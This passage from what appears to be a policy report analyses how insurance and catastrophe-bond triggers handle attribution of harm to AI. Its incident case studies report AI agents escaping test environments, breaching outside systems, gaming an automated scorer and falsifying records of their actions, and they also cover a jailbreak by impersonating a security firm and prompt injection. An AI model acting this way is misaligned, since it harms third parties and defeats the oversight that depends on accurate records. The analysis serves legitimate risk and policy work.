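The OECD wording, by contrast, is too broad. Gale points out that even a statistical model might qualify. A bank's insurer could classify logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, as AI even if the bank has used it for thirty years.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) narrow the EU's definition by excluding basic data processing, simple prediction and established methods such as linear and logistic regression. They treat many years of use as a sign that a method falls outside the definition. That is a strange criterion for liability, since an old formula can harm as many loan applicants as a new one. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025)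 argues that the definition does cover logistic regression. The guidelines also exclude a chess program that searches through moves using hand-written scoring rules, although the OECD uses such a program, IBM's Deep Blue, to explain symbolic AI. The guidelines aren't binding, and the insurers' forms don't include even these limits.

Some forms have more obvious drafting faults. Frederick Mutual's exclusion defines AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence". A filing that Philadelphia Insurance later withdrew defined generative AI as the content that an AI tool produces. Cincinnati's definition starts with the OECD's broad wording but ends with a phrase that seems to limit it to generative systems. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* describes Berkley's definition as open to many readings and perhaps understandable only to expert AI engineers.

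The OECD intentionally left liability out of its definition, and it advises anyone applying the definition in a specific context to add criteria that narrow it. Some insurance forms also seem to follow an old version of the text. Bloomberg Law found a policy covering AI that pursues "human-defined objectives", a phrase the OECD deleted in 2023. An insurer could argue that this policy doesn't cover an agent that set its own intermediate goal, such as getting out of a test environment, although this is one of the events a buyer would most want to insure.

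A catastrophe bond could avoid the problem by naming the models it covers, along with their later versions and any copies modified by others. Everyone could then agree on whether a system was on the list. However, the bond would not cover a new model from a developer that nobody had thought to include.

### Actor, tool, source of bad information, shared component

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, note that it is often unclear whether AI caused a loss, was the tool someone used, was the product that failed, or was only part of the background. Separating these four roles helps when writing triggers, because each leads to a different argument about cause.

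An AI system is an actor when it takes the harmful step itself and no person chose that step, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In a less serious case, reported by Hindustan Times, an agent submitted fake tips about unsolved murders. The causal chain from system to harm is short in these cases, and most of the argument is about which company is responsible for the system.

An AI system is a tool when a person intends the harm and uses the system to cause it. The engineering firm Arup lost £20 million after employees approved a transfer during a video call with deepfake copies of their colleagues. Criminals planned the fraud and employees approved the payment, and a defendant would rely on both decisions. The newsletter *The coverage gap* wrongly lists this among losses with "no human decision in the causal chain".

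An AI system acts as a source of bad information when someone believes its false output and nobody intends harm. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. The parties in such cases usually dispute reliance, meaning whether the person acted on the answer and whether it was reasonable to do so.

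An AI system is a shared component when many firms build on it and one fault affects them all. Trout and colleagues mention a vulnerability that could have leaked customer data from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce product. Security researchers usually find such flaws before criminals do, so insurers have little experience with the claims they cause.

### Four causal tests and one attack

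Suppose a man wants to poison a town through its water supply, but the program he wrote to reach the treatment plant's controls doesn't work. He asks a coding assistant for help. A software company built the assistant on a frontier developer's model and switched off a filter that would have blocked his request. The model repairs the program. The plant's operator never changed the factory password on its controls, so he gets in, and 120 people die. In this case, the model is a tool.

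**"Arising out of"**, the phrase used in the ISO exclusions, is the loosest test. California courts generally read it to require only a minimal causal connection, while the Texas Supreme Court has read it to require that the harm would not have happened otherwise. On the California reading, the deaths clearly arise out of generative AI. The broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that CG 40 47 may apply even if AI was only one contributing factor. Bloomberg Law contrasts "arising out of" with exclusions of claims "for" a particular loss, which are narrower. In July 2026, a lawyer told Insurance Journal that no leading case had yet addressed how courts will interpret the AI exclusions.

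CG 40 47, as PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces it, could exclude coverage for policyholders who never used AI, because its wording does not require that they did. If the plant's liability policy included the form, the insurer could refuse to cover the families' claims because the attacker used AI. A court might well reject that argument, since courts tend to read exclusions narrowly. But insurers will have more chances to make it as more criminals use chatbots.

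**Material contribution** requires that the model's help was more than a trivial part of what produced the harm. In the classic British case, *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker fell ill after breathing silica dust from two sources. His employer was at fault for only one, but the House of Lords held it liable because that dust had contributed materially to his disease. SB 53 and the New York law use similar language to define catastrophic risk. In the poisoning case, the answer depends on how stuck the man was. The model's repair was probably trivial if he was one typing error away from success, but it was material if he had failed for six months. This test is easier to meet than the next one because nobody has to show that he would have failed without the model, but there is no agreed threshold for "material".

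**But-for cause** requires that the 120 people would have survived if the model had not helped. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI that neither death would have happened but for his "relationship" with ChatGPT. A federal judge let the case continue in April 2026 without deciding whether that was true, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge observed that whether the chatbot caused the mother's death and whether it caused the son's suicide were not necessarily the same question. If courts decide causation separately for each death, even for deaths linked to the same conversations, a trigger of 100 chatbot deaths could require a separate finding for each one.

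**Proximate cause** is the strictest test. In a lawsuit, it normally requires that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct and that it was a foreseeable result of that conduct. A crime by someone else can break the chain of causation, unless the risk of that crime was what made the defendant's conduct careless.

OpenAI is relying on related arguments in lawsuits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University by a gunman who had used ChatGPT. In September, it argued that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October, it argued that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT failed to "connect the dots" between the gunman's questions.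 Brown (2026), in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, replies that questions about how guns work or when a campus is busy are innocent on their own, and that the gunman may have asked them in separate sessions. The plaintiffs have amended their claims, and on 25 November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

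The poisoned families have a stronger argument that the harm was foreseeable, because a request to repair a program that reaches a water plant's controls is harder to mistake for curiosity. They could still lose their case against the developer, which would blame the attacker, the missing filter and the factory password.

Insurance lawyers also use "proximate cause" to mean the dominant cause of a loss. A court could hold the developer liable because the attack was a foreseeable result of releasing the model, but also find that the man's crime was the dominant cause of the deaths. A policy that covered only losses "proximately caused by AI" might then pay nothing towards the damages awarded against the developer.

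### The attributable share

But-for cause is a yes-or-no question, but the evidence for it often consists of probabilities. Let p0 be the chance of the harm without the model and p1 the chance with it. Among the harms that happen when the model is available, the share that would not have happened without it is:

(p1 − p0) / p1

Suppose 100,000 people attempt the same attack. If p0 is 0.2%, 200 of them succeed without the model. If p1 is 0.5%, 500 succeed with it. The model accounts for the extra 300, so the attributable share is 300 out of 500, or 60%. Although nobody can tell which successes are the extra 300, any one success has a 60% chance of being among them. That meets the usual standard of proof in civil cases, which is "more likely than not".

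If the model raises the chance only to 0.35%, 350 people succeed, and 150 of those successes (43%) are due to the model. The claim fails even though the model raised the risk by three quarters. The share due to the model exceeds one half only if the model more than doubles the risk.

This all-or-nothing rule gives developers poor incentives. A developer whose model raised the risk from 0.2% to 0.35% would pay for none of the 150 extra disasters, while one whose model raised it to 0.5% would pay for all 500, including 200 that would have happened anyway. If the first developer instead paid 43% of the damages in each of the 350 disasters, the total would equal the full cost of the 150 its model added. A catastrophe bond could work the same way, with investors losing 43% of their principal. But the parties would then have a reason to fight over every percentage point, not just over whether the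 share exceeded 50%.

The formula also assumes that the model never prevents a harm that would otherwise have happened. Suppose that 50 of the 200 people who would have succeeded alone fail because the model's bad code alerts the plant. Only 150 of the 350 successes would then have happened anyway, and the other 200 are due to the model. The true share is 57%, which passes. So the formula gives the minimum share due to the model, provided that p0 and p1 are measured on similar groups of people.

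The result depends on which people the experts compare. For attackers with no programming experience, the model might raise the chance of success from 0.05% to 0.35%, which would make it responsible for 86% of the final chance. For professional hackers, it might raise the chance from 1% to 1.1%, which would make it responsible for 9%. The families' expert would call the man a novice and the developer's expert would call him a skilled hacker. Both would be partly right, because he had written a program that almost worked.

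### What would have happened without the model

The parties will argue most about p0, because "without the model" is ambiguous. It can mean that the attacker had no AI model at all, only search engines, manuals and other people, or that he lacked this particular model and would have used a rival's model or an open one that anybody can download.

If p1 is still 0.5% and the chance without any AI was 0.2%, the attributable share is 60%. If rival models would have helped almost as much, p0 might be 0.45%, and the share falls to 10%. If three developers sell equally helpful models, each can argue that the other two models would have helped almost as much as its own. Each developer then has a share of 10% and owes nothing, though their models together account for 60% of the disasters.

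The families would reply that the law doesn't usually excuse people because someone else was ready to do the same thing. A poisoner is guilty of murder even if a second poisoner was waiting outside. This argument is good when the defendant has done something wrong in itself, but weaker when the model supplied ordinary facts, because the families then have to argue that those facts made a difference. In the Florida State case, the gunman could have learned when the student union was busy by walking past it, so p0 must have been close to p1 for that piece of information.

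The baseline, p0, also rises as open models improve, so the same help from the same model could have an attributable share of 60% at the start of a three-year policy and 10% at the end. A developer could lower its own share by releasing an open version of an older model.

A contract can settle this in advance by specifying the comparison. SB 53 does this in part, since its exception for publicly available information does not cover information that came from other AI models. For a fund that all frontier developers pay into, the sensible comparison is a world without AI, because it makes no difference to the fund whose model the attacker used. For a policy covering one developer, the comparison might be the open models available on the day cover began. That would leave some victims of AI without cover, but the insurer could estimate p0 before setting the price.

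### Developer, deployer and user

Attributable shares can add up to more than 100% of a loss. In the poisoning case, suppose that the filter would have made the model useless to the attacker. Removing the model would then lower the chance of success from 0.5% to 0.2%, and so would switching the filter back on. The developer's share is therefore 60%, and so is the share of the software company that deployed the model. These shares add up to 120% because they cover the same 300 disasters. The attacker's share is 100%, since there would be no attack without him, and the plant's might be as high if a proper password would have stopped him.

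Courts deal with this by first deciding who was a cause and then dividing the damages by another measure, usually each party's share of fault. A trigger that pays "to the extent caused by" an AI system omits that second measure, and causation alone can't determine how to divide the damages. The contract has to specify the division, for example by fixing percentages in advance or by making one party liable for all the damages, as nuclear law does with the plant's operator.

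The law is particularly unsettled for developers at the top of the supply chain. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an open American model. If the chatbot gives patients false advice, the local firm's liability is fairly clear, but the American developer's is not. The patients' stronger claim may therefore be against the company with less money to compensate them.

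Insurers also distinguish between causes by excluding upstream failures, such as those of a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which other companies build their products. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements, and concluded that dependence on a few such models was the only genuinely new insurability problem among the hardest cases. Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses from foundation model failures such as outages, false outputs and defects.

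That exclusion would give a policyholder reason to contradict itself. In the example of the hospital whose AI system gives wrong advice about doses, the insurer owes nothing if the fault lay in the foundation model, but pays if it lay in how the hospital set the system up. So the hospital must show its insurer that the mistake was its own, while in court against the patients' families it would rather blame the developer. The families' lawyers would want to use what it told the insurer against it. Only technical logs can show which fault occurred, so Trout and colleagues concede that insurers can't enforce the exclusion unless they require policyholders to keep those logs.

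The policy's wording matters as much as the records. Everything a chatbot writes comes in some sense from its foundation model, so an exclusion of losses "arising out of" the upstream model could remove nearly all the cover. "Failure" is also hard to define. In 2025 OpenAI deliberately made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the update after many users found it sycophantic. An insurer could call the update a defect, while a policyholder could call it a design choice. In the poisoning case the model did exactly what the user asked, so an exclusion limited to failures might not apply.

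Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent reads, is another borderline case. It could be a weakness of the foundation model, the deployer's mistake in letting the agent read untrusted pages, or a criminal break-in. Leung and colleagues consider it uncertain whether cyber policies would class prompt injection as unauthorised access to a computer system.

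### Harm from many agents together

The but-for test fails in a different way when many agents contribute to one harm. Suppose 10,000 purchasing agents, working for hundreds of hospitals and distributors, detect signs of an insulin shortage and order a little extra. Each agent treats the others' orders as confirmation and orders more, until stocks run out and patients die. The shortage would have been just as bad if any one agent had done nothing, so no single agent is a but-for cause, even though together they caused all of the harm.

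Trout and colleagues cite a taxonomy by Hammond and others that lists three kinds of multi-agent failure: miscoordination, as with the insulin; conflict, when agents pursue incompatible goals; and collusion, when they cooperate against their users or society. They also describe an early feedback loop from 2023. Users got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to play an "evil" character and posted the results online. When the chatbot then found those posts in web searches, the character became easier to bring out. No multi-agent failure has yet caused a catastrophic loss, and Trout and colleagues leave open how insurance policies should treat one.

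The looser tests would include the insulin deaths, but under them the shortage arises out of every one of the 10,000 agents, so a distributor whose agent ordered a single extra box could lose its cover under an ISO exclusion. A better clause would pay if the harm was sufficiently greater than it would have been without any of the agents. That establishes AI as the cause without choosing an agent. It would work for a fund that pays victims directly, but not for liability insurance, which pays only once a particular party owes damages.

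### NotPetya and the war exclusion

Insurers have already fought over a policy that depended on attribution without defining it. In June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world, causing damage that the White House later estimated at about $10 billion. The drug company Merck lost the use of tens of thousands of computers and claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers, including Ace American, refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents. They pointed out that the American and British governments had blamed the Russian military for the attack.

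The exclusion had no test for whether a government was responsible for a cyberattack, or for whether a cyberattack could be warlike. In *Merck v. Ace*, a New Jersey appeals court ruled in 2023 that the exclusion applied only if military action was involved, and that an attack on an accounting program and its users didn't qualify. The insurers therefore lost whether or not Russia was responsible. The remaining parties settled in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack.

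To prevent a repeat, the insurance market Lloyd's of London required standalone cyber policies from 31 March 2023 to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function or defend itself. The policies also had to set out a "robust basis" for deciding which state was behind an attack. Model clauses published by the Lloyd's Market Association in 2021 had already proposed one, in which the main factor was whether the government of the country where the damaged computers were located had blamed another state. Until it did, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference about who was responsible, and no loss was payable. If the government took unreasonably long, the insurer had to prove attribution from other evidence.

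This is clearer than the exclusion in Merck's policy, but it has drawbacks. The United States took almost eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya, and an insurer could have withheld payment throughout. Merck had damaged computers in several countries, so attribution would have depended on several governments. Governments may also have their own reasons not to assign blame publicly. Lawfare's *A Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Premature* doubts that official certification would be any more reliable, noting that the US Treasury never certified the 2013 Boston bombing as terrorism. In 2023 the association replaced its clauses with versions that let both sides consider any objectively reasonable evidence, or that left out the paragraph on attribution.

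The AI exclusions have the same flaw as Merck's policy, because they depend on the phrase "arising out of" but define only the technology. American courts usually resolve ambiguities in standard policies against the insurer that wrote them, so policyholders may win many of the early cases. The sponsor of a catastrophe bond can't count on that rule, because both sides negotiate the text with lawyers.

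AI triggers also lack the government attributions that Lloyd's could start from. Governments sometimes name the state behind a cyberattack, but none routinely names the AI model behind a disaster. A future attack like NotPetya could require both findings if a state's hackers used an AI agent to spread the software. A victim whose cyber policy excludes state-backed attacks and whose liability policy excludes AI would then have to dispute the state's role with one insurer and the model's role with the other.

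## Attribution tested on real incidents

Four incidents since 2025 show how the thresholds and causal tests work on real evidence. In two, AI models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In another, spies used a model to attack about 30 organisations. In the fourth, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using Binance's own AI tool. Only the Binance theft exceeded a catastrophe threshold, and the AI's contribution to it is the least clear of the four.

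| Incident | Role of the AI | But-for cause? | On SB 53's list of causes? | Over 50 casualties or $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Actor | Yes, taking the agents together | Yes | No |
| Four intrusions during Anthropic's tests | Actor | Yes, along with a set-up error | Probably | No |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Tool | Unknown | Probably not | No such loss reported |
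| Binance theft, October 2026 | Tool, or only background | Unknown | Probably not | Yes |

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models: GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on the market, and a research model it never meant to release. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it had turned off some safeguards and that the test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet. The agents escaped the environment on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's live systems, read private data and downloaded four private code repositories.

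About 1,200 agents had been communicating on a message board they improvised, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the nonprofit METR with Redwood Research. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

When Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model the agent used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI didn't know either, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. The companies traced the breach to an OpenAI model on 20 July, when credentials that OpenAI found in its agents' files matched ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. Attribution took only four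 days, but it depended on OpenAI searching its own records and telling Hugging Face what it found. Without that, Hugging Face would have struggled to claim on any policy that covered a particular developer's models.

The breach passes every causal test if the agents are treated as a group. No person chose the target or ordered the attack. It is less certain that the breach passes if the tests are applied to a single agent. One instance of the research model carried out the main break-in and others copied its methods, so removing that instance might have stopped the attack or only delayed it.

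The harm was also foreseeable. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over an internal server. OpenAI made some repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again a day later. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

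If a contract listed the models it covered, the list would probably have included GPT-5.6 Sol but not the research model, a prototype that only a few OpenAI staff used. The GPT-5.6 agents had a smaller part in the breach. Among other things, they ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied some rows of private data. An insurer could argue that it owed only for what those agents did, and someone would then have to separate the cost of their acts from the rest.

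The breach fits two of the causes on SB 53's list, since the agents escaped OpenAI's control and carried out a cyberattack without supervision. It falls far short of the harm the law requires, because nobody was hurt and nobody has reported a loss close to $1 billion. It is less clear whether the breach was a near miss. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, suggests that another breach like this could hit a bank or a hospital. OpenAI could reply that the agents chose Hugging Face to look for material about their test, which a hospital would not have.

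### Four intrusions during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, and it added a fourth incident in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Anthropic had given the models an exercise to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment, built by the outside company Irregular, connected to the internet.

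Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, copied user data in bulk, and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic is most worried by the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

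Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the fourth incident, from January, was not discovered until August, when staff were collecting records for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

The investigators could test a but-for claim by experiment, which is impossible with a human defendant. They restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, changed the evidence it saw and checked whether it still attacked. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when clues suggested that nobody had authorised the attack. Stronger hints that the systems were real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model, which had stopped by itself in the real incident, usually carried on in the reruns, so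 it may have stopped by chance. These experiments provide better evidence about causation than most courts see, but running them requires access to the model.

It is less clear whether the intrusions are of a listed kind. The models carried out cyberattacks in runs of 10 to 34 hours with no human taking part, which probably satisfies SB 53, though they didn't escape, because the connection was already open. The stalled Illinois bill SB 3444 would be harder to apply because it depends on whether the conduct would be a crime if a human did it. Computer-crime laws usually require the intruder to know that the access is unauthorised, so a person who sincerely thought the intrusion was an exercise might be innocent.

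So the classification could depend on what Mythos 5 believed. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. But it was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, and tests of its internal workings gave weak evidence that its stated confidence was not always genuine. It would be unwise to make a billion-dollar payment depend on such evidence.

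### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude. It made this public two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to a summary of the findings by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm doing defensive testing, and targeted about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation.

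That figure measures how much of the work Claude did, which is different from the attributable share. If the group broke into four organisations with Claude's help but would have broken into three without it by assigning more people, the attributable share is 25%, even though Claude did most of the work. A model that did 2% of the work could have a share of 100% if the attack depended on that work and the attackers couldn't do it themselves. No published evidence shows how many organisations the group would have broken into without Claude. State hackers have other people and tools, and the security blogger mbgsec (2025) says this group had plenty of Chinese models to choose from. If those would have helped nearly as much, Claude's share was small.

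Mbgsec also complains that Anthropic released no technical data that would let anyone else investigate. Everything known about the model's role therefore comes from Anthropic, which sold access to it. Anthropic volunteered the 80 to 90% figure when no liability depended on it.

The campaign probably falls outside SB 53's list, because the law covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and here people directed the model. This is a large gap, because even if the group had used Claude to cause $5 billion of damage, its supervision of the attack could have kept the damage from counting as a catastrophe.

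### The Binance theft

Binance lost about $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026, in probably the largest cryptocurrency theft ever. The company published its account five days later. According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), the preparation began in June, when a Binance wallet engineer downloaded a tampered installer. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had learned about his role and his colleagues. In September they infected another employee's computer through a fake job interview. On 20 October they used that computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two more engineers' devices, one of which had permission to access the wallet systems. They emptied the wallets nine days later.

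The loss clearly exceeds $1 billion. Financial Watch's *Binance CEO Teng Apologises for $6.3 Billion October Hack* (2026) reports that stablecoin issuers and law enforcement agencies have frozen between $2.7 billion and $3 billion of the stolen assets. Even if Binance recovers all of that, its loss will be at least $3.3 billion. The theft also looks like a single incident. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reports that the thieves were still withdrawing money nearly four hours after they started. The months of preparation all served one attack.

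Identifying the thieves was easier than working out what the AI did. The FBI blamed North Korea on 31 October, two days after the theft and far faster than the US attributed NotPetya. North Korea denies involvement. But the FBI did not establish how the thieves got in, according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026). On 30 October, The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) reported no evidence of AI use. Binance disclosed the role of its AI tool four days later, so anyone who ruled on an AI trigger that first weekend would have relied on incorrect facts.

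News reports of Binance's findings don't name the model behind the tool or explain what it did. Binance refers to "compromised internal AI tooling", and ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* describes a flaw in the tool. These descriptions fit at least two explanations. The attackers may have got the model to do something harmful on employees' machines, in which case the model contributed to the theft. Or they may have taken over the software around the model and used its access rights, in which case any internal program with the same rights would have worked equally well. Under SB 53, the question is whether a frontier model contributed, and in the second case it didn't, even though the theft depended on an "AI tool".

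Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the rest of the attack did not require language models. UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, which summarises his comments to the Jerusalem Post, lists the other elements as an infected package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad permissions. This is a good argument against calling the theft an AI attack, and it puts much of the responsibility on Binance, which controlled the permissions. The tool could still be one of several but-for causes, so the argument doesn't settle causation.

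The attributable share depends on how likely the thieves were to succeed without the tool. Suppose that, starting from one infected computer, they had a 60% chance with it. If the chance without it was 20%, the attributable share is two thirds, or $4.2 billion of the loss. If the chance without it was 50%, the share is one sixth, or about $1.05 billion, which would just reach a $1 billion threshold in a clause that counted only the AI's share of the damage. If the clause also excluded the frozen money, that share would be at most $600 million and the clause would pay nothing.

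The available evidence can support either estimate. Binance says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean attacks in 2026, many of which used similar methods. A developer defending its model would say that such persistent attackers would have found another way in. A claimant would say that ordinary methods had failed 57 times and that the one attempt known to have used the AI tool succeeded. An investigator choosing between the two estimates would need to know what other routes were open from the infected computer on 20 October, and Binance holds the records of that. Its co-chief executive said in early December that it had hired outside firms to audit its systems, but the company has given no completion date.

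Even a clear finding that the AI model contributed would probably not make the theft a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Nobody built a weapon, and people directed the attack, so it was not a cyberattack without human oversight. One could argue that the hijacked tool had escaped its user's control, but the law refers to a model evading control, which is an odd description of a tool that thieves had seized. It is also unknown whether the model was large enough for the law to cover. The ARCH Act, a model bill, has no list of causes, so the result under it would depend almost entirely on whether the AI model caused the loss. If it did, its developer could owe billions of dollars for a theft that better permissions at Binance might have prevented.

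An insurance exclusion could reach much further. If Binance had a crime policy that excluded losses "arising out of" generative AI, the insurer could use California's loose reading of that phrase to refuse the whole claim because of the events of 20 October. It might even cite the events of June. According to The Block, the engineer downloaded the tampered installer while trying to get an AI coding tool, whereas Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026) reports that the AI tool itself had been tampered with. Neither version involves an AI system doing anything, but an insurer reading the exclusion literally could rely on either.

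Public registers can attribute incidents to AI just as loosely. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) counts a theft from users of Coldcard wallets as an AI incident because the manufacturer had used AI to check its software and the AI missed the flaw. The AI made no difference compared with no check at all, so its attributable share on that baseline is zero, but the share might be large compared with a careful human reviewer. The register can list an incident without choosing a baseline, and its summary is AI-generated, so a contract that paid whenever the register listed an incident would have a very loose standard.

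### Accounts from the party that may have to pay

In every case except Hugging Face's, nearly all the facts about the AI came first from a company that might owe money. This includes Binance, which was the victim of the theft but would also have been the defendant if it had not repaid its customers. Hugging Face, the victim in its case, published a detailed technical account on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI did, but only OpenAI could say which models were involved and what they were trying to do.

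Such accounts can change in ways that affect whether an insurer pays. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it thought they were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and found that the models had been reckless and had discounted evidence that the systems were real. If Irregular had a professional liability policy that excluded failures of foundation models, the insurer would pay for an ordinary set-up mistake under the July account but could blame the model and refuse under the September one. Anthropic's second explanation is more credible because it reflects worse on the company, but by then the insurer would already have paid based on the first.

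Outside investigators help, but the terms of their access matter. METR and Redwood sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and they relied heavily on AI to read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. OpenAI set the range of dates and could redact non-public information. It did not show them its own report before publication, and checking that report was outside their task. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Investigators in that position are useful for research, but a bond investor about to lose $500 million would want one who depended less on the developer's goodwill.

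The agents had also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it assessed. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report leaves out the instructions the company gave the agents. Anyone dividing the blame between the model and the people running the test would want to read them.

Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate with wider access, including to staff, who may share confidential information. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents at every developer, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It has documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results.

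### When the test itself was at fault

Both sets of test incidents began with a human mistake. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environment had been properly isolated, which makes the misconfiguration a but-for cause of all the harm. The instructions also did not specify which systems the models were allowed to attack. At OpenAI, the agents that set up and used the message board usually had tasks that the test designers had unintentionally made impossible. They could not succeed legitimately, so they looked for ways to cheat.

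The models' conduct also contributed to the harm. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. With the newer models as the baseline, about 63% of the harm is attributable to Mythos 5's worse conduct, or (80 − 30) / 80. With a properly isolated test as the baseline, 100% is attributable to the set-up error. Both figures can be right because the same harm can be attributed to more than one cause. The 63% figure is rough, since Anthropic doubts how well simulated results carry over to the real world.

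A separate incident suggests that fixing the set-up would not have been enough. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own test, and the model again took unauthorised actions on live systems, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The same intrusion could therefore meet both a trigger that requires a "model failure" and one that requires an "operational error", or each insurer could blame the other cause and refuse to pay. A developer that buys the two policies from different insurers would benefit from having both policies state who pays first when a model misbehaves in a badly configured test.

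## Types of payout trigger and the errors each makes

Some payout triggers require finding out where an incident came from or what an AI did in it. Tracing the Hugging Face breach to OpenAI took four days, and more than a month after the Binance theft, it is still unclear what the AI tool did. Other triggers use a published number, such as wind speed or hours without power. These pay faster but can pay for the wrong event.

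### One blackout under four triggers

Suppose an AI agent running on a frontier developer's model breaks into the control systems of a regional power grid in January. Five million customers lose power for three days, 90 people die, and losses total $12 billion, of which insurers cover $8 billion. The developer has sponsored a $500 million catastrophe bond.

**An indemnity trigger** pays according to the actual loss or the damages a court awards. For example, a bond might cover whatever the developer owes between $1 billion and $1.5 billion. If victims sue and the developer owes $1.3 billion after all appeals, the bond pays $300 million. The payout matches the developer's debt exactly within the covered range, but it could take six years to arrive. It may also fall well short of the harm, since victims who can't prove causation get nothing. The developer can also influence the payout through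 settlements. Once its bill passes $1 billion, it has less reason to resist a generous settlement, because investors pay each extra dollar up to $1.5 billion. Investors can limit this problem by making the developer bear part of every loss.

**A parametric trigger** pays a preset sum when a measured quantity reaches a stated value, whatever the loss. The parties choose the quantity, the threshold and the data source in advance, and after the event someone looks up the figure. This bond might pay all $500 million if the grid operator's records show at least four million customers without power for 48 hours. The blackout easily qualifies. Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan write in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* that such triggers can pay within days or weeks, while indemnity triggers take months or years.

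But an ice storm could meet the same condition, while an attack that cut power for 47 hours would not. Adding the words "because of an AI system" would rule out the ice storm but bring back the dispute over attribution. The developer can't easily alter the grid's records. The grid operator could alter them, or prolong the outage by reconnecting the last districts slowly, so it should not share in the payout.

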